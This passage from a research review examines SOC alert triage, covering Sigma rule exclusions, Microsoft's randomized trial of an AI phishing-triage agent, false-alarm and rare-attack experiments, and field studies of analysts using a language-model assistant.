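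But a SOC can also switch a rule off or add its own exclusions. Security Onion lets customers attach filters to a supplied rule, for instance to ignore a nightly vulnerability scan. The public history does not include these local filters, so it can't show how much a given SOC has suppressed.

The evidence from deployed network rules is quite different. Vermeer, van Eeten and Gañán, in *Ruling the Rules* (2022), studied 130,000 rules that a security provider used to monitor hundreds of networks. Most of the rules never changed, and the provider deleted few except in occasional purges. *Ruling the Unruly* found that most of the rules a commercial SOC had acquired from outside probably used no exclusions. One likely reason, according to the interviews in *Alert Alchemy*, is that supplier updates overwrite a customer's edits, so customers tend to switch off a noisy rule altogether. Switching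 off a rule hides more than an exclusion would, and a count of exclusions would miss it.

The 86.7 per cent figure therefore describes Sigma's public collection, and a SOC would have to examine its own rules and filters to learn its rate. The histories also contain no alerts or attacks, so they cannot show whether any exclusion ever hid a real intrusion. Because the rules are public, an intruder could try to exploit their exclusions.

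### Who answers for the total

Sigma comes close to Bovens's idea of accountability for a single exclusion. The history shows who made the change and when, other detection engineers review the rules, and anyone can file an objection. The reason for the exclusion can be harder to find, because most of the matched commit messages do not mention false alarms, though some rules explain their exclusions in comments.

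Nobody has the same duty to justify all the exclusions together. The rule mentioned above still has 24 exclusions in force, and nobody knows what share of attacks they hide. If each hid a different 1 per cent of the attacks the rule could otherwise catch, together they would hide 24 per cent, a total loss that no maintainer proposed or reviewer approved.

That rule detects programs that handle Windows' backup copies of files, which both backup software and ransomware do. In October 2022, a maintainer excluded whole installation folders. According to a comment, users should replace the main program folder with the exact applications they need to exclude. This is a sensible division of work, because Sigma's maintainers cannot know what each organisation runs. But the broad exclusion was still there in April 2026, and a SOC that imports rules automatically may never see the comment.

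Dhananjeyan and U propose giving each exclusion an expiry or review date, and warning maintainers when they are about to narrow the only rule for a technique. Sigma could adopt both, but only the organisation using a rule can judge whether an exclusion suits its network. The system owner who approves the import is the obvious person to answer for that judgement, if the vendor lets them see the rule. Kaspersky tells customers in *Exclusions in a Sigma rule* that the contents of the Sigma rules it supplies are its intellectual property and are hidden from them. Customers can add exclusions to those rules but can't see the existing ones.

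## Controlled experiments on analysts

An experiment can show how people respond to a ranking or a suggested verdict if researchers randomly divide them into groups, give every group similar alerts and change only what the software shows them. Rule histories and tests on recorded alerts cannot show this because they do not involve analysts. Such experiments are rare, partly because security staff are hard to recruit. The most informative is a trial that Microsoft published in October 2025 about one of its own products.

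### The Microsoft phishing trial

Many organisations ask employees to report suspected phishing emails, and most of the reported emails are harmless. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an AI agent that classifies each reported email as malicious or not and writes a short justification. In normal use, the agent closes the emails it classifies as not malicious, so analysts never review them.

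Bono randomly assigned 167 analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups:

- Control (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- Aware (56 people) saw the emails that the agent judged malicious first. Each email came with the agent's verdict and justification.
- Blind (59 people) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without verdicts or any mention of AI.

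The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of the 93 malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors to see how analysts respond to them. To simulate a missed attack, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached the justification from a similar harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 notice got the justification for a real one.

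Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent had classified four attacks and 19 harmless emails correctly, and one attack and one harmless email incorrectly. Its precision and recall were therefore both 80 per cent, which Bono describes as close to Microsoft's internal measurements. In the Aware and Blind groups, the five emails the agent had labelled "malicious" filled the first five places, and the attack it had missed was among the other 20.

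Bono told the Aware group that about 80 per cent of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95 per cent of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Analysts earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. Their pay depended on points and speed, and ranged from $35 to $85 for those who made an honest effort.

### More attacks found per minute

The headline result is a calculation that analysts with the agent could find up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the Control group, a rate nobody in the trial reached. Every analyst judged all 25 emails, and Bono calculated how quickly the Aware group would have found attacks if they had read only the emails that the agent judged malicious.

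The factor of 6.5 also depends on the agent making no mistakes and on about 12 per cent of emails being malicious, as in the original sample. Under those assumptions, most of the gain arises because the shortened queue contains only attacks, whereas about one in every eight or nine emails in the full queue is an attack. If 20 per cent of emails are malicious and the agent's precision and recall are both 80 per cent, the factor drops to 3.1.

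By comparing the Aware group with the Blind group, Bono attributed about 83 per cent of the gain in speed to putting suspected attacks first and hiding the rest, and about 17 per cent to the verdicts and justifications.

Measuring attacks found per minute favours a system that hides emails, because it ignores attacks in the hidden emails. Bono therefore also compared recall. With the agent at 80 per cent, analysts reading the shortened queue would have found 70 per cent of attacks, against 79 per cent for the Control group. Adjusting for experience shrank the gap to 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Bono concludes that the gains in speed "imply no protection costs", but a rough calculation from the published p-value suggests that the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 8. One of the trial's research questions gives 3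 points as an example of an acceptable gap.

### When the agent was wrong

Splitting the trial's results by whether the agent was right reveals more about analysts' judgement. The Control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its results show how people judge the same kinds of email unaided.

| Type of email | Called malicious by Aware group | Called malicious by Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that the agent judged malicious | 88% | 82% |
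| Harmless email that the agent judged malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless email that the agent judged not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Attack that the agent judged not malicious | 54% | 83% |

Analysts did not seem to accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts automatically. They accepted the wrong ones 54 per cent of the time, but the Control group made the same mistake almost as often without any advice. The Aware group also spent about 50 per cent longer on malicious emails than the Control group. But each analyst saw only one email wrongly labelled malicious, so the true difference between the groups could be as large as 25 percentage points.

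"Not malicious" verdicts had a clear effect. Aware analysts missed 46 per cent of the attacks that the agent had cleared, while the Control group missed 17 per cent. These figures also rest on one email per analyst (about 26 misses out of 56 and 9 out of 52), so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the observed difference.

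Bono argues that this supports hiding the emails that the agent judges harmless. Analysts who review them mostly agree with the agent, so the review takes time and catches little. The argument is somewhat persuasive if a SOC plans to show the agent's verdict on every email.

However, the Control group caught 83 per cent of the same attacks. People could notice the agent's mistakes, but did so less often when the screen labelled the email harmless. On this reading, displaying the verdict weakened the check, and a SOC could respond by removing the verdict instead of the email.

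Calling the Aware group's behaviour automation bias may be too harsh, though. Those analysts knew that 19 out of 20 "not malicious" verdicts were correct, so they could reasonably want stronger evidence before disagreeing. The scoring also rewarded agreement. On the 20 emails that the agent cleared, an analyst with the Aware group's error rates would average 18.5 points out of 23, compared with 15.7 for one with the Control group's. An analyst who agreed with the agent every time, without opening any emails, would have earned 19.

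The Control group caught more attacks partly because it was more inclined to label emails malicious, including 35 per cent of the harmless ones. In a SOC, someone would have to investigate those false alarms.

### The choice worked through for 1,000 emails

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 100 are attacks, and the agent's precision and recall are both 80 per cent. It judges 100 emails malicious and is right about 80 of them. The 900 that it judges harmless include the other 20 attacks. If analysts behave as they did in the trial, the SOC has these options for the 900:

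| Treatment of the 900 emails | Attacks missed, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 880 | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide them | 20 | 0 | None |
| Show them with the verdict | 9 | 123 | 27 hours |
| Show them without the verdict | 3 | 308 | 36 hours |

Bono reports reading times in seconds, but the unit must be minutes, because nobody could open a folder of evidence and judge it in two seconds. The Control group's figures are 1.9 for a malicious email, 2.4 for a harmless one and 56.9 in total. Five malicious and 20 harmless emails at those rates come to 57.5, so the total must cover the whole queue of 25. The table uses 1.8 minutes per email with the verdict and 2.4 without.

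Analysts who read the 900 emails with the verdict would find about 11 attacks, spending roughly two and a half hours per attack, plus the time to follow up 123 false alarms. In the 100 emails that the agent judges malicious, they would find about 70 attacks in four to five hours, or roughly four minutes per attack. Microsoft is clearly right that analysts should read those 100 first. Whether they should go on to the 900 depends on what a missed attack would cost the organisation, which the trial did not measure.

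Analysts also miss some of the attacks that the agent flags. At the trial's rates, they would miss about 10 of the 80 with the agent's help and 14 without it. Across all 1,000 emails, a SOC would miss about 30 attacks if it hid the 900, about 19 if analysts read everything with verdicts, and about 18 if they read everything without AI. For detection alone, verdicts from an agent with 80 per cent recall did about as much harm as good. If the agent's recall were 95 per cent and analysts behaved the same way, they would miss about 14 attacks in total with verdicts and 18 without. That advantage is uncertain, because the agent's apparent help with the attacks it flagged was not statistically significant.

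If a SOC showed only the "malicious" verdicts to combine the advantages of both, analysts would soon realise that the agent considers any email without a verdict harmless. Asking analysts for their own judgement on every email before revealing the agent's may work better. This step helped in some of the experiments Green reviewed, but Bono did not test it.

Displaying the verdict could also put analysts in Elish's "moral crumple zone", because the records for nine missed attacks would show that an analyst had read the email and called it harmless. At the Control group's rate, analysts would have caught five or six of those nine without the verdict, but the individual records would not show which ones.

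### What the trial leaves open

The verdict may not explain all of the increase in missed attacks, because the Aware and Control groups also saw the emails in different orders. Aware analysts saw a run of mostly malicious emails, then the planted attack among 20 that were nearly all harmless. They may have relaxed once the attacks seemed to be over. The Control group saw the planted attack at a random point. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without the verdicts, so its miss rate would show which factor mattered. A rate of about 17 per cent would mean that the verdict caused the increase, and about 46 per cent would mean that the order did. Bono does not report the Blind group's miss rate for planted attacks, so the effect of order on errors remains unknown.

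The planted errors also differ from real ones. Bono made them from attacks that the agent had caught, so the emails contained signs that software could recognise. Attacks that the agent misses may be harder for people to spot too, in which case even analysts who see no verdict would miss more than 17 per cent. A real agent's justification would fit its email better than a borrowed one, and might be more persuasive.

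Microsoft had a commercial interest in the result, although it published the figures that count against its product. The trial also covered only one task, in which everything an analyst needed was in one folder, whereas investigating a network alert can mean searching several systems for evidence that may not exist. The analysts worked for a bonus for about an hour, with no superior who might later ask them to explain a miss. This could matter because automation bias appears to vary with accountability as well as with the task and the interface, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

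Analysts with less than a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the attacks than more experienced analysts did, perhaps because junior staff handle more reported phishing in their normal work.

### More false alarms in the queue

Ranking and filtering also change how often analysts come across a real attack. Researchers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington tested this effect with Cry Wolf, a web application that imitates an alert queue. Each alert reports "impossible travel", meaning that someone logged in to an account from two cities in less time than it takes to travel between them (Roden and Layman, 2020, *Cry Wolf*). An intruder may have the password, but a phone or a virtual private network can produce the same pattern. Participants had a playbook with typical travel times and advice on telling the cases apart.

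*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports results from 51 participants, mostly recruited through computing courses and mailing lists. Each judged 50 alerts. In one group, 25 of the alerts were false (50 per cent), and in the other, 43 were (86 per cent). No participant knew the rate in advance or received feedback.

| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
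|---|---|---|
| Share of real attacks escalated | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Precision of escalations | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Time for all alerts | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The group with more false alarms took 40 per cent longer, and only a third of the alerts it escalated were real attacks. Most of this fall in precision is the base-rate effect that Axelsson described, although the paper presents it as a decline in performance. Suppose people always escalate 80 per cent of real attacks and 20 per cent of false alarms. With 25 of each, they escalate 20 attacks and 5 false alarms, a precision of 80 per cent. With 7 attacks and 43 false alarms, they escalate about 5.6 and 8.6, and precision drops to 39 per cent although their judgement has not changed. The average share of correct decisions in the experiment was almost the same in both groups, at 75 and 76 per cent.

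Most of the work of the second-tier analysts who receive the escalations would be wasted whatever the reason, but the reason does affect the remedy. Better training for first-tier staff would help less than a queue with fewer false alarms.

The extra time is harder to interpret. People may check more carefully when they distrust the alerts, or false alarms may take longer to judge. The paper does not compare decision times for true and false alarms.

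The experiment found no significant difference in the share of attacks that people escalated, but this does not rule out that false alarms reduce it. The medians are close, but the averages are 78 per cent in the group with fewer false alarms and 69 per cent in the other. By a rough calculation, the true reduction could be as much as 20 percentage points. An 86 per cent false-alarm rate is also mild, since about one alert in 13,000 at the Illinois centre came from a successful attack, compared with one in seven in the experiment.

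An earlier write-up, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019), suggests that frequent false alarms may even help analysts by teaching them what normal activity looks like. An experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012), which the later paper cites, suggests the opposite. People who practised on a set of alerts in which 52 per cent were real later caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms than people who practised on a set in which 12 per cent were real. Both groups took the same final test, in which 32 per cent of alerts were real, so the difference came from their practice.

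### Rare attacks

Other experiments have made attacks much rarer. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, had people handle 300 emails in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the messages. People were significantly more likely to fall for attacks at the 1 per cent rate. Across the three rates, accuracy followed a roughly logarithmic curve:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log(share of messages that are attacks)

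On such a curve, accuracy falls by the same number of percentage points each time the share halves, whether from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1. The curve can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy would eventually drop below zero, so it can't be used to predict accuracy at a share of one in 13,000.

Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox". As software stops more attacks, people see fewer of them and become worse at catching the rest. Sawyer (2015) had found that people in driving, cyberattack and battlefield simulations were also more accurate when targets were more frequent.

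Time pressure may make the problem worse. In *Cyber Vigilance* (2016), Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues asked 24 volunteers at an American air force base to watch columns of network addresses for 40 minutes and press a key when the newest entry matched an earlier one. The display updated 8 or 16 times a minute, and a match appeared in 5 or 20 per cent of updates.

| Speed of display | Matches found when 5% of updates | Matches found when 20% of updates |
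|---|---|---|
| 8 updates a minute | 89% | 89% |
| 16 updates a minute | 56% | 77% |

Rarity made no difference to detection at the slower speed but lowered it by 21 points at the faster one. With only six people in each condition, this pattern fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Average detection also fell from about 80 per cent in the first half hour to 69 per cent in the last ten minutes. Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge that a computer could do this matching perfectly, and participants had only three seconds to respond. A triage analyst can usually take longer over an alert, so the numbers don't transfer directly to a SOC. The results still suggest that when attacks are rare, analysts who are asked to get through more alerts per hour will miss a larger share of them.

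A ranking raises the prevalence of attacks at the top of the queue, where analysts should therefore find them easier to spot. It leaves hardly any attacks in the rest of the queue, so an attack that the score placed too low is where people are most likely to overlook it. Automatic blocking of obvious attacks, as at the Illinois centre, also makes attacks rarer among the alerts that people see.

This matters when a SOC has analysts check a sample of closed alerts. The reviewers expect almost all the alerts to be harmless, and they may know that software has already closed them. If they catch only 54 per cent of the attacks, as the Aware group did with emails that the agent had cleared, a sample in which they find ten attacks contains about 19. A SOC could reduce the error by mixing closed alerts, unmarked, into the ordinary queue. It could also plant a few known attacks and use the share that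 reviewers find to correct the estimate.

### Severity labels and explanations

Anchoring is the tendency for an initial number or label to pull later judgements towards it. An analyst who sees "low" beside an alert may find the same evidence less worrying than one who sees "high". Researchers could test this by showing identical alerts to similar analysts and varying only the label, and could test the effect of position by varying only an alert's place in the queue. No published experiment on security analysts appears to have done either. Roden and Layman announced an anchoring study on the Cry Wolf platform for summer 2020, but no results seem to have followed.

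Roden and Layman's existing data contain at most a hint. The playbook rated European cities "medium concern", and they expected this might lead people to escalate some harmless trips between those cities. Two of those alerts were among the ones participants most often got wrong. But both also involved nearly impossible travel times, which would have looked suspicious whatever the rating.

Research on related tasks makes an effect plausible. Wesslen, Santhanam and colleagues (2018), in *Anchored in a Data Storm*, studied anchoring among 94 people who used charts and maps to identify Twitter accounts that spread misinformation. Their task differed a good deal from triage, because they were using an unfamiliar tool, while analysts see the same labels every day and learn how far to trust them. In older experiments reviewed in the 2023 Cry Wolf paper, people who were told that an alarm was right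 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time complied with it at about that rate. The Microsoft trial fits this pattern for one kind of verdict. Analysts who had learned that 80 per cent of "malicious" verdicts were correct accepted about 81 per cent of them.

SOCs may already have data that could help measure how an incident's colour affects analysts. Microsoft Defender incidents that score 84 and 86 present almost the same risk and sit close together in the queue, but the first is orange and the second red. A sharp difference in how analysts treat them would probably come from the colour. Albright used a similar cut-off to study how recommendations affected Kentucky judges.

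Researchers have studied explanations more than labels. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of presenting AI advice to 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged four alerts with each version. Accuracy was 65 per cent when the screen showed only the AI's confidence, 71 per cent with a written reason, 78 per cent with a statement of what would have changed the advice, and 82 per cent when people saw the confidence and could open a written reason.

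These results suggest that a bare score is the least useful form of advice, which is relevant to SOCs whose queues show little else. But every version included AI advice, so the study cannot show whether any version was better than no advice. It also does not separate missed attacks from false alarms or report how people did when the advice was wrong. Rajhans warns that simple "High Risk / Low Risk" labels led people to accept or reject advice too quickly, but the study deliberately left out such labels, so its results cannot support the warning.

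Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose adding the cost of mistakes to the display. If a missed attack costs C_FN and a false alarm costs C_FP, an analyst should escalate any alert whose probability of being an attack is at least

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

When a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the escalation threshold t is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. An interface that displays only "20 per cent likely to be an attack" might therefore lead analysts to close alerts they should escalate.

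Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their proposed display on a public dataset by simulating analysts' decisions, with no human participants. The program assumed that people would escalate at 50 per cent under an ordinary display and at 9 per cent under the new one. With the new display, one model's missed attacks fell from 27,400 to 77, while false alarms rose by half, but this shows only that a lower threshold misses fewer attacks. They also plan a study with 40 participants, which has no results yet.

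### Differences between analysts

Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, tested four working analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications company. The analysts reviewed sets of the company's past alerts with all scores and earlier verdicts removed. Two models had chosen some of the sets, and another was a random selection from the remaining alerts. The analysts did not know which was which.

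In the main comparison, 73 per cent of the alerts that analysts escalated from the set selected by both models were real threats, compared with 62 per cent from the random set. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.42), because only one analyst reviewed the first set and escalated 22 alerts. The paper is also inconsistent, as it describes the alerts that both models selected as 100 per cent threats but gives a figure of 39.6 per cent for the set that the analyst reviewed.

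The analysts' disagreement is more striking. Three of them reviewed the same 2,000 random alerts, about half of which were threats according to the company's earlier verdicts:

| Analyst | Alerts escalated | Share of threats found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 62% | 99.9% | 80% |
| A2 | 17% | 5% | 14% |
| A4 | 24% | 25% | 51% |

On average, the analysts agreed no more often than chance would predict. A2 did much worse than random escalation, which would have been right about half the time. The analysts may have had different ideas of what deserves escalation, or the earlier verdicts may be a poor guide to the truth. Sessions lasted about 45 minutes, so if each set took one session, analysts spent little more than a second on each of the 2,000 alerts.

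Ghifiardi and Rachman argue that good alert selection makes analysts more consistent. In a set chosen by one of the models, every alert that two analysts escalated was a real threat, and they agreed moderately well. But the two found only 16 and 35 per cent of the threats in that set, so part of their agreement came from both closing alerts that were real threats.

With four people, differences between individuals can easily hide or imitate the effect of a ranking. The Microsoft trial could detect a 29-point effect because it had more than 50 analysts in each group, so such differences largely averaged out. The disagreement also gives reason to doubt that analysts' discretion is a dependable check on software, because whether a real threat in the random set went any further at this company depended largely on who opened the alert.

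## Studies inside working security operations centres

The Microsoft phishing trial controlled what each analyst saw by removing most of what surrounds an analyst at work. Researchers inside a working SOC lack that control, but they can watch analysts handle alerts from a network they know, with their usual tools, and ask what managers and customers expect of them. Few SOCs allow this, so the studies are small and several cover a single centre. They provide better evidence of how analysts reach a verdict than of how often analysts in general get it wrong.

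### Right decisions, weak explanations

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe. They gave the analysts six cases from the SOC's own records, all several weeks old. The analysts had their normal access to the SIEM and a database that lists what each machine is for. They had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a real security problem or a false alarm, and write down why.

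The analysts got 60 of 72 decisions right, or 83 per cent. The researchers generally accepted an explanation if it showed that the analyst understood the cause of the alert, or if it would help a colleague. By that standard, only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with an adequate explanation. Three came with none, so 39 per cent of the explanations that analysts wrote for correct decisions were good enough. (The paper's counts for the individual cases add up to 23 rather than 22.)

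| Case | Correct decisions, out of 12 | Adequate explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that a firewall rule allows | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to a botnet's control server | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checks for an internet connection | 9 | 2 |
| Wi-Fi retransmissions classed as malicious | 9 | 3 |
| Quarantined PowerShell script | 10 | 4 |

The vulnerability scan was easy to explain because the machine database identified the source as the organisation's own scanner. Analysts found the developers' traffic almost as easy to judge, but the reason for it lay in how the business worked, which the log did not record. Some said it just felt normal. In the botnet case, some analysts gave the name of the alert as their reason or pasted in the SIEM's output, so their explanations only repeated what the software had already shown them.

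The 83 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted four of the six cases as false alarms and an analyst who dismissed everything would have scored 67 per cent. On the two real threats, analysts made 19 correct decisions out of 24. The right answer to the Windows case is also unclear. The researchers treat it as harmless in the paper's main description, but in a footnote they call it a true alarm because that machine should never have made those connections. If the footnote is right, the overall score drops to 75 per cent.

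Neither experience nor confidence seemed to predict who would explain well. One analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, and another with a low opinion of their own SOC skills wrote several good explanations. The best performers compared several fields in the logs and checked them against the machine database. These results show that experience does not guarantee a good explanation, but a sample of 12 people is too small to show that it makes no difference.

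Many analysts complained of missing information, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database. With only five minutes per case, they had little time to look for it. Moosmann and colleagues accept that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly, since they had little practice at writing explanations. The analysts also worked alone, whereas in a normal shift they could have asked a colleague. The study therefore measures what analysts can write under time pressure, which may be much less than they know, although a later reader of the ticket will have only what they wrote.

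### What junior analysts check

One remedy is to tell analysts what to look for. For *‘Give Me Structure’*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) worked with senior staff at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven to divide an investigation into 13 checks. These cover whether the alert is relevant, what other alerts surround it, what the affected machine normally does, and whether there is evidence of a successful attack. Ten newly recruited first-tier analysts then judged 80 alerts each, five of them using the new process. A senior analyst had judged 50 of the alerts in advance, so the researchers could mark 100 decisions in each group.

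Analysts with the process got 92 of the 100 right, and those without it got 82. The researchers describe this as making analysts "2.5 times more likely" to be accurate, but that figure compares odds, the number of right decisions for each wrong one:

(92/8) / (82/18) = 11.5 / 4.6 ≈ 2.5

The chance of a right decision rose only from 82 to 92 per cent, and the whole gain came from alerts that deserved escalation. Analysts with the process recognised 39 of these 44 alerts, while analysts without it recognised 29. Both groups got 53 of the other 56 alerts right.

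The researchers gave the process, and extra training in it, to the first five recruits and used the next five as the comparison group, rather than assigning people at random. The extra training or a stronger first intake could explain some of the difference. Two of the five analysts without the process scored 90 per cent, as did three of the five with it. Most of the gap comes from two scores of 70 and 75 per cent in the comparison group.

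The analysts' notes are more informative than the averages. One analyst dismissed a real botnet alert because the connection contained only ten packets, which was "below 50". The SOC used that figure for repeated password guessing, which is a different problem. The analyst's private cut-off hid the attack as effectively as a software threshold would have, but nobody had approved it or recorded it in a setting.

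Two others dismissed a malware alert because rules of its type, which are based on fingerprints of encrypted connections, had usually produced false alarms. Analysts who followed the process also knew this, and one said such alerts were "never interesting for us", but they escalated this one after finding that it was related to another malware alert. Like the Sophos model, analysts learn which categories are usually harmless. The process helped by making them look for evidence about the particular case.

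At the same SOC, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues asked five junior analysts to think aloud during 400 investigations (*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, 2025). The analysts considered context, such as connection logs, in 97 per cent of the investigations, but each of the other three kinds of evidence in only about half. When they used an alert's history, they nearly always relied on memory, and the researchers saw only one search in the SIEM for how often an alert had fired before. History is often the reason for dismissing an alert, but a junior analyst with three months' experience remembers very little of it.

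About a year later, four analysts from a new intake carried out 36 investigations with a tool that listed the four kinds of evidence and ran some of the searches for them. They checked an alert's relevance every time and looked at related alerts in 89 per cent of investigations. For alerts from real attacks, the median number of actions fell from 8 to 5.5. The comparison did not measure whether the analysts' verdicts were right. The tool seemed to prolong the simplest cases by encouraging analysts to keep collecting evidence after they had enough. In a queue where nearly all alerts are harmless, a few extra steps on each one leave many others unread.

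### An AI assistant in a live SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how analysts accepted and rejected a machine's advice on real alerts. Two doctoral students joined a university SOC and worked shifts as first-tier analysts during 14 months of fieldwork. They also built the Companion, a language-model assistant that searches the SOC's systems for evidence about an alert and drafts the closing report. It cannot close a ticket or change anything on the network.

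For the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use the Companion on live alerts. The researchers examined 108 tickets from six analysts, three of whom accounted for 100. The analysts used some or all of the draft's text in 98 tickets (91 per cent), including 35 where they used it word for word, but they kept its verdict in only 72 (67 per cent). In 34 tickets they deleted the Companion's recommended action and filed the report without one.

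The published counts imply the following verdicts:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst said benign | Analyst said uncertain | Analyst said malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

These analysts changed 36 of the machine's verdicts, but they made 34 of those less serious, and they accepted all 38 "benign" verdicts. Perhaps those 38 alerts were all harmless, as most alerts are, but nobody independently investigated them again, so we cannot tell from the study whether the analysts missed anything. In the phishing trial, analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed more attacks than those who saw no verdict.

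Some of the overrides show what local knowledge can add. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 concerned a single service that opens a tunnel from a private device to the internet. The Companion rated each alert suspicious on its own, but the analysts knew that students routinely set up such tunnels. That was a reasonable basis for closing the alerts, although it would also help an intruder who used the same service.

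In the seven outright disagreements, the Companion labelled the alert malicious and the analyst labelled it benign. Banstola and colleagues judged only one to be a clear error by the Companion. The alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background information, and the Companion reported that malware as if it were on the machine. They considered the other six matters of judgement. In four of those, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the disagreement was partly about whether a failed attack should count as benign. The researchers built the system they were assessing, and an outsider might have classified some of the six differently.

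Analysts used the Companion for only three tickets in its first four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the web pages and search results behind each finding. Over the last four weeks of the study, analysts used it for 48 per cent of all tickets. The researchers think the screenshots caused the increase because they let analysts check a finding quickly, and because the model could not invent an image of the original source as it could a sentence. This is plausible, but during the same months analysts were also getting used to the tool and adapting its instructions to their habits.

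It is harder to tell how carefully the analysts checked. One caught an invented web address by asking where it had come from. In 91 of the 108 tickets, the analyst sent no further message after starting the investigation, but may still have read the evidence closely before filing the report. Managers had let only more experienced staff use the tool, and the SOC had not officially approved it, so analysts used it at their own risk. Both conditions encourage caution and would probably disappear in an ordinary rollout.

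The researchers estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30 to 50 per cent of their time. That estimate depends on the analysts' recollection of how long tickets used to take. One of them estimated that a routine ticket took 8 minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30, but closed tickets with the Companion in a median of 20.6 minutes. The measured times include interruptions, so even this analyst may have saved time, but the records are not enough to determine how much.

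### Are false alarms the main problem?

Researchers can observe what analysts do with an alert once they open it, but mostly have to ask them why they chose that alert. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs. In the survey, 47 per cent said they worked through alerts by severity rating, and 58 per cent said they relied on their knowledge of normal network activity.

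Interviewees described starting with alerts from the tools they trusted. They most trusted rules their own team had written for the network, and least trusted products that raised alerts without explaining them. Analysts therefore add their own unrecorded ranking to the software's. They may leave an alert until later because it came from a particular vendor's product, even if that product gave it a high score.

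The "99%" in the study's title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alerts that are false positives. A survey respondent gave a very different figure, 50 genuine alerts out of 200. Neither figure is a measurement, but 14 of the 20 survey respondents said that their tools often produced false positives, and only two disagreed.

This seems to contradict a 2019 interview study by Faris Bugra Kokulu and colleagues in which, according to Alahmadi and colleagues, practitioners did not regard false positives as a significant problem. But in the 2023 paper on structured investigations, Kersten and colleagues list high false-positive rates among the problems Kokulu's team identified, along with performance metrics that managers and analysts disagreed about. The two accounts are compatible if false alarms were a problem in those SOCs but not the main one.

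Much of the remaining conflict probably comes from differences in what analysts call a false positive. An analyst who counts every benign trigger may well arrive at 99 per cent, while one who counts only faulty alerts will give a much lower figure for the same queue. Respondents to the Alahmadi survey could therefore report frequent false positives while splitting evenly on whether intrusion detection systems were inadequate at detecting attacks.

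The distinction also affects the remedy, because a more accurate detector would not remove benign triggers. One interviewee had a customer that sold a piece of furniture whose name included "drop table", also a command for deleting part of a database. Every sale set off an alert for a database attack. At another SOC, analysts investigated a flood of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool somebody had installed without telling them. Better communication within the organisation would have prevented that alert more easily than a better model.

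### From false alarms to missed attacks

Practitioners who use language models have begun to worry about missed attacks. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people, from first-line analysts to heads of security, at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance on the models as the greatest of the five risks discussed, mainly because a model's mistake could let an attack go unnoticed.

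One manager warned that people who use a model every day and find that it works may skip a review because that is easier, and then skip it again. The model could eventually make more and more of the decisions without anyone having decided that it should. The researchers had not measured this, but a few participants admitted that they did not always check a model's output. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, habit and explanations that sound convincing even when wrong. Some also thought that sharing a decision with a machine made analysts feel less accountable for it.

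Participants considered inexperienced analysts the most vulnerable. That is reasonable where spotting an error takes expertise. But research on automation has found complacency among experts too, so senior reviewers are not a complete safeguard.

Most interviewees wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. The model would then dismiss fewer attacks, but the queue would be longer. If analysts skip checks because of time pressure and fatigue, the extra alerts would also weaken the human check meant to catch the model's mistakes. Whether this approach is worthwhile depends on how much spare time analysts have, which cannot be determined from interviews.

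Many of the same people were nevertheless eager to adopt the technology. They felt competitors and attackers were already using it, and one engineer called the pressure to adopt "immense". The spread of AI triage is therefore poor evidence that practitioners trust it, since SOC managers who think they have no choice may buy a tool their own staff consider risky.

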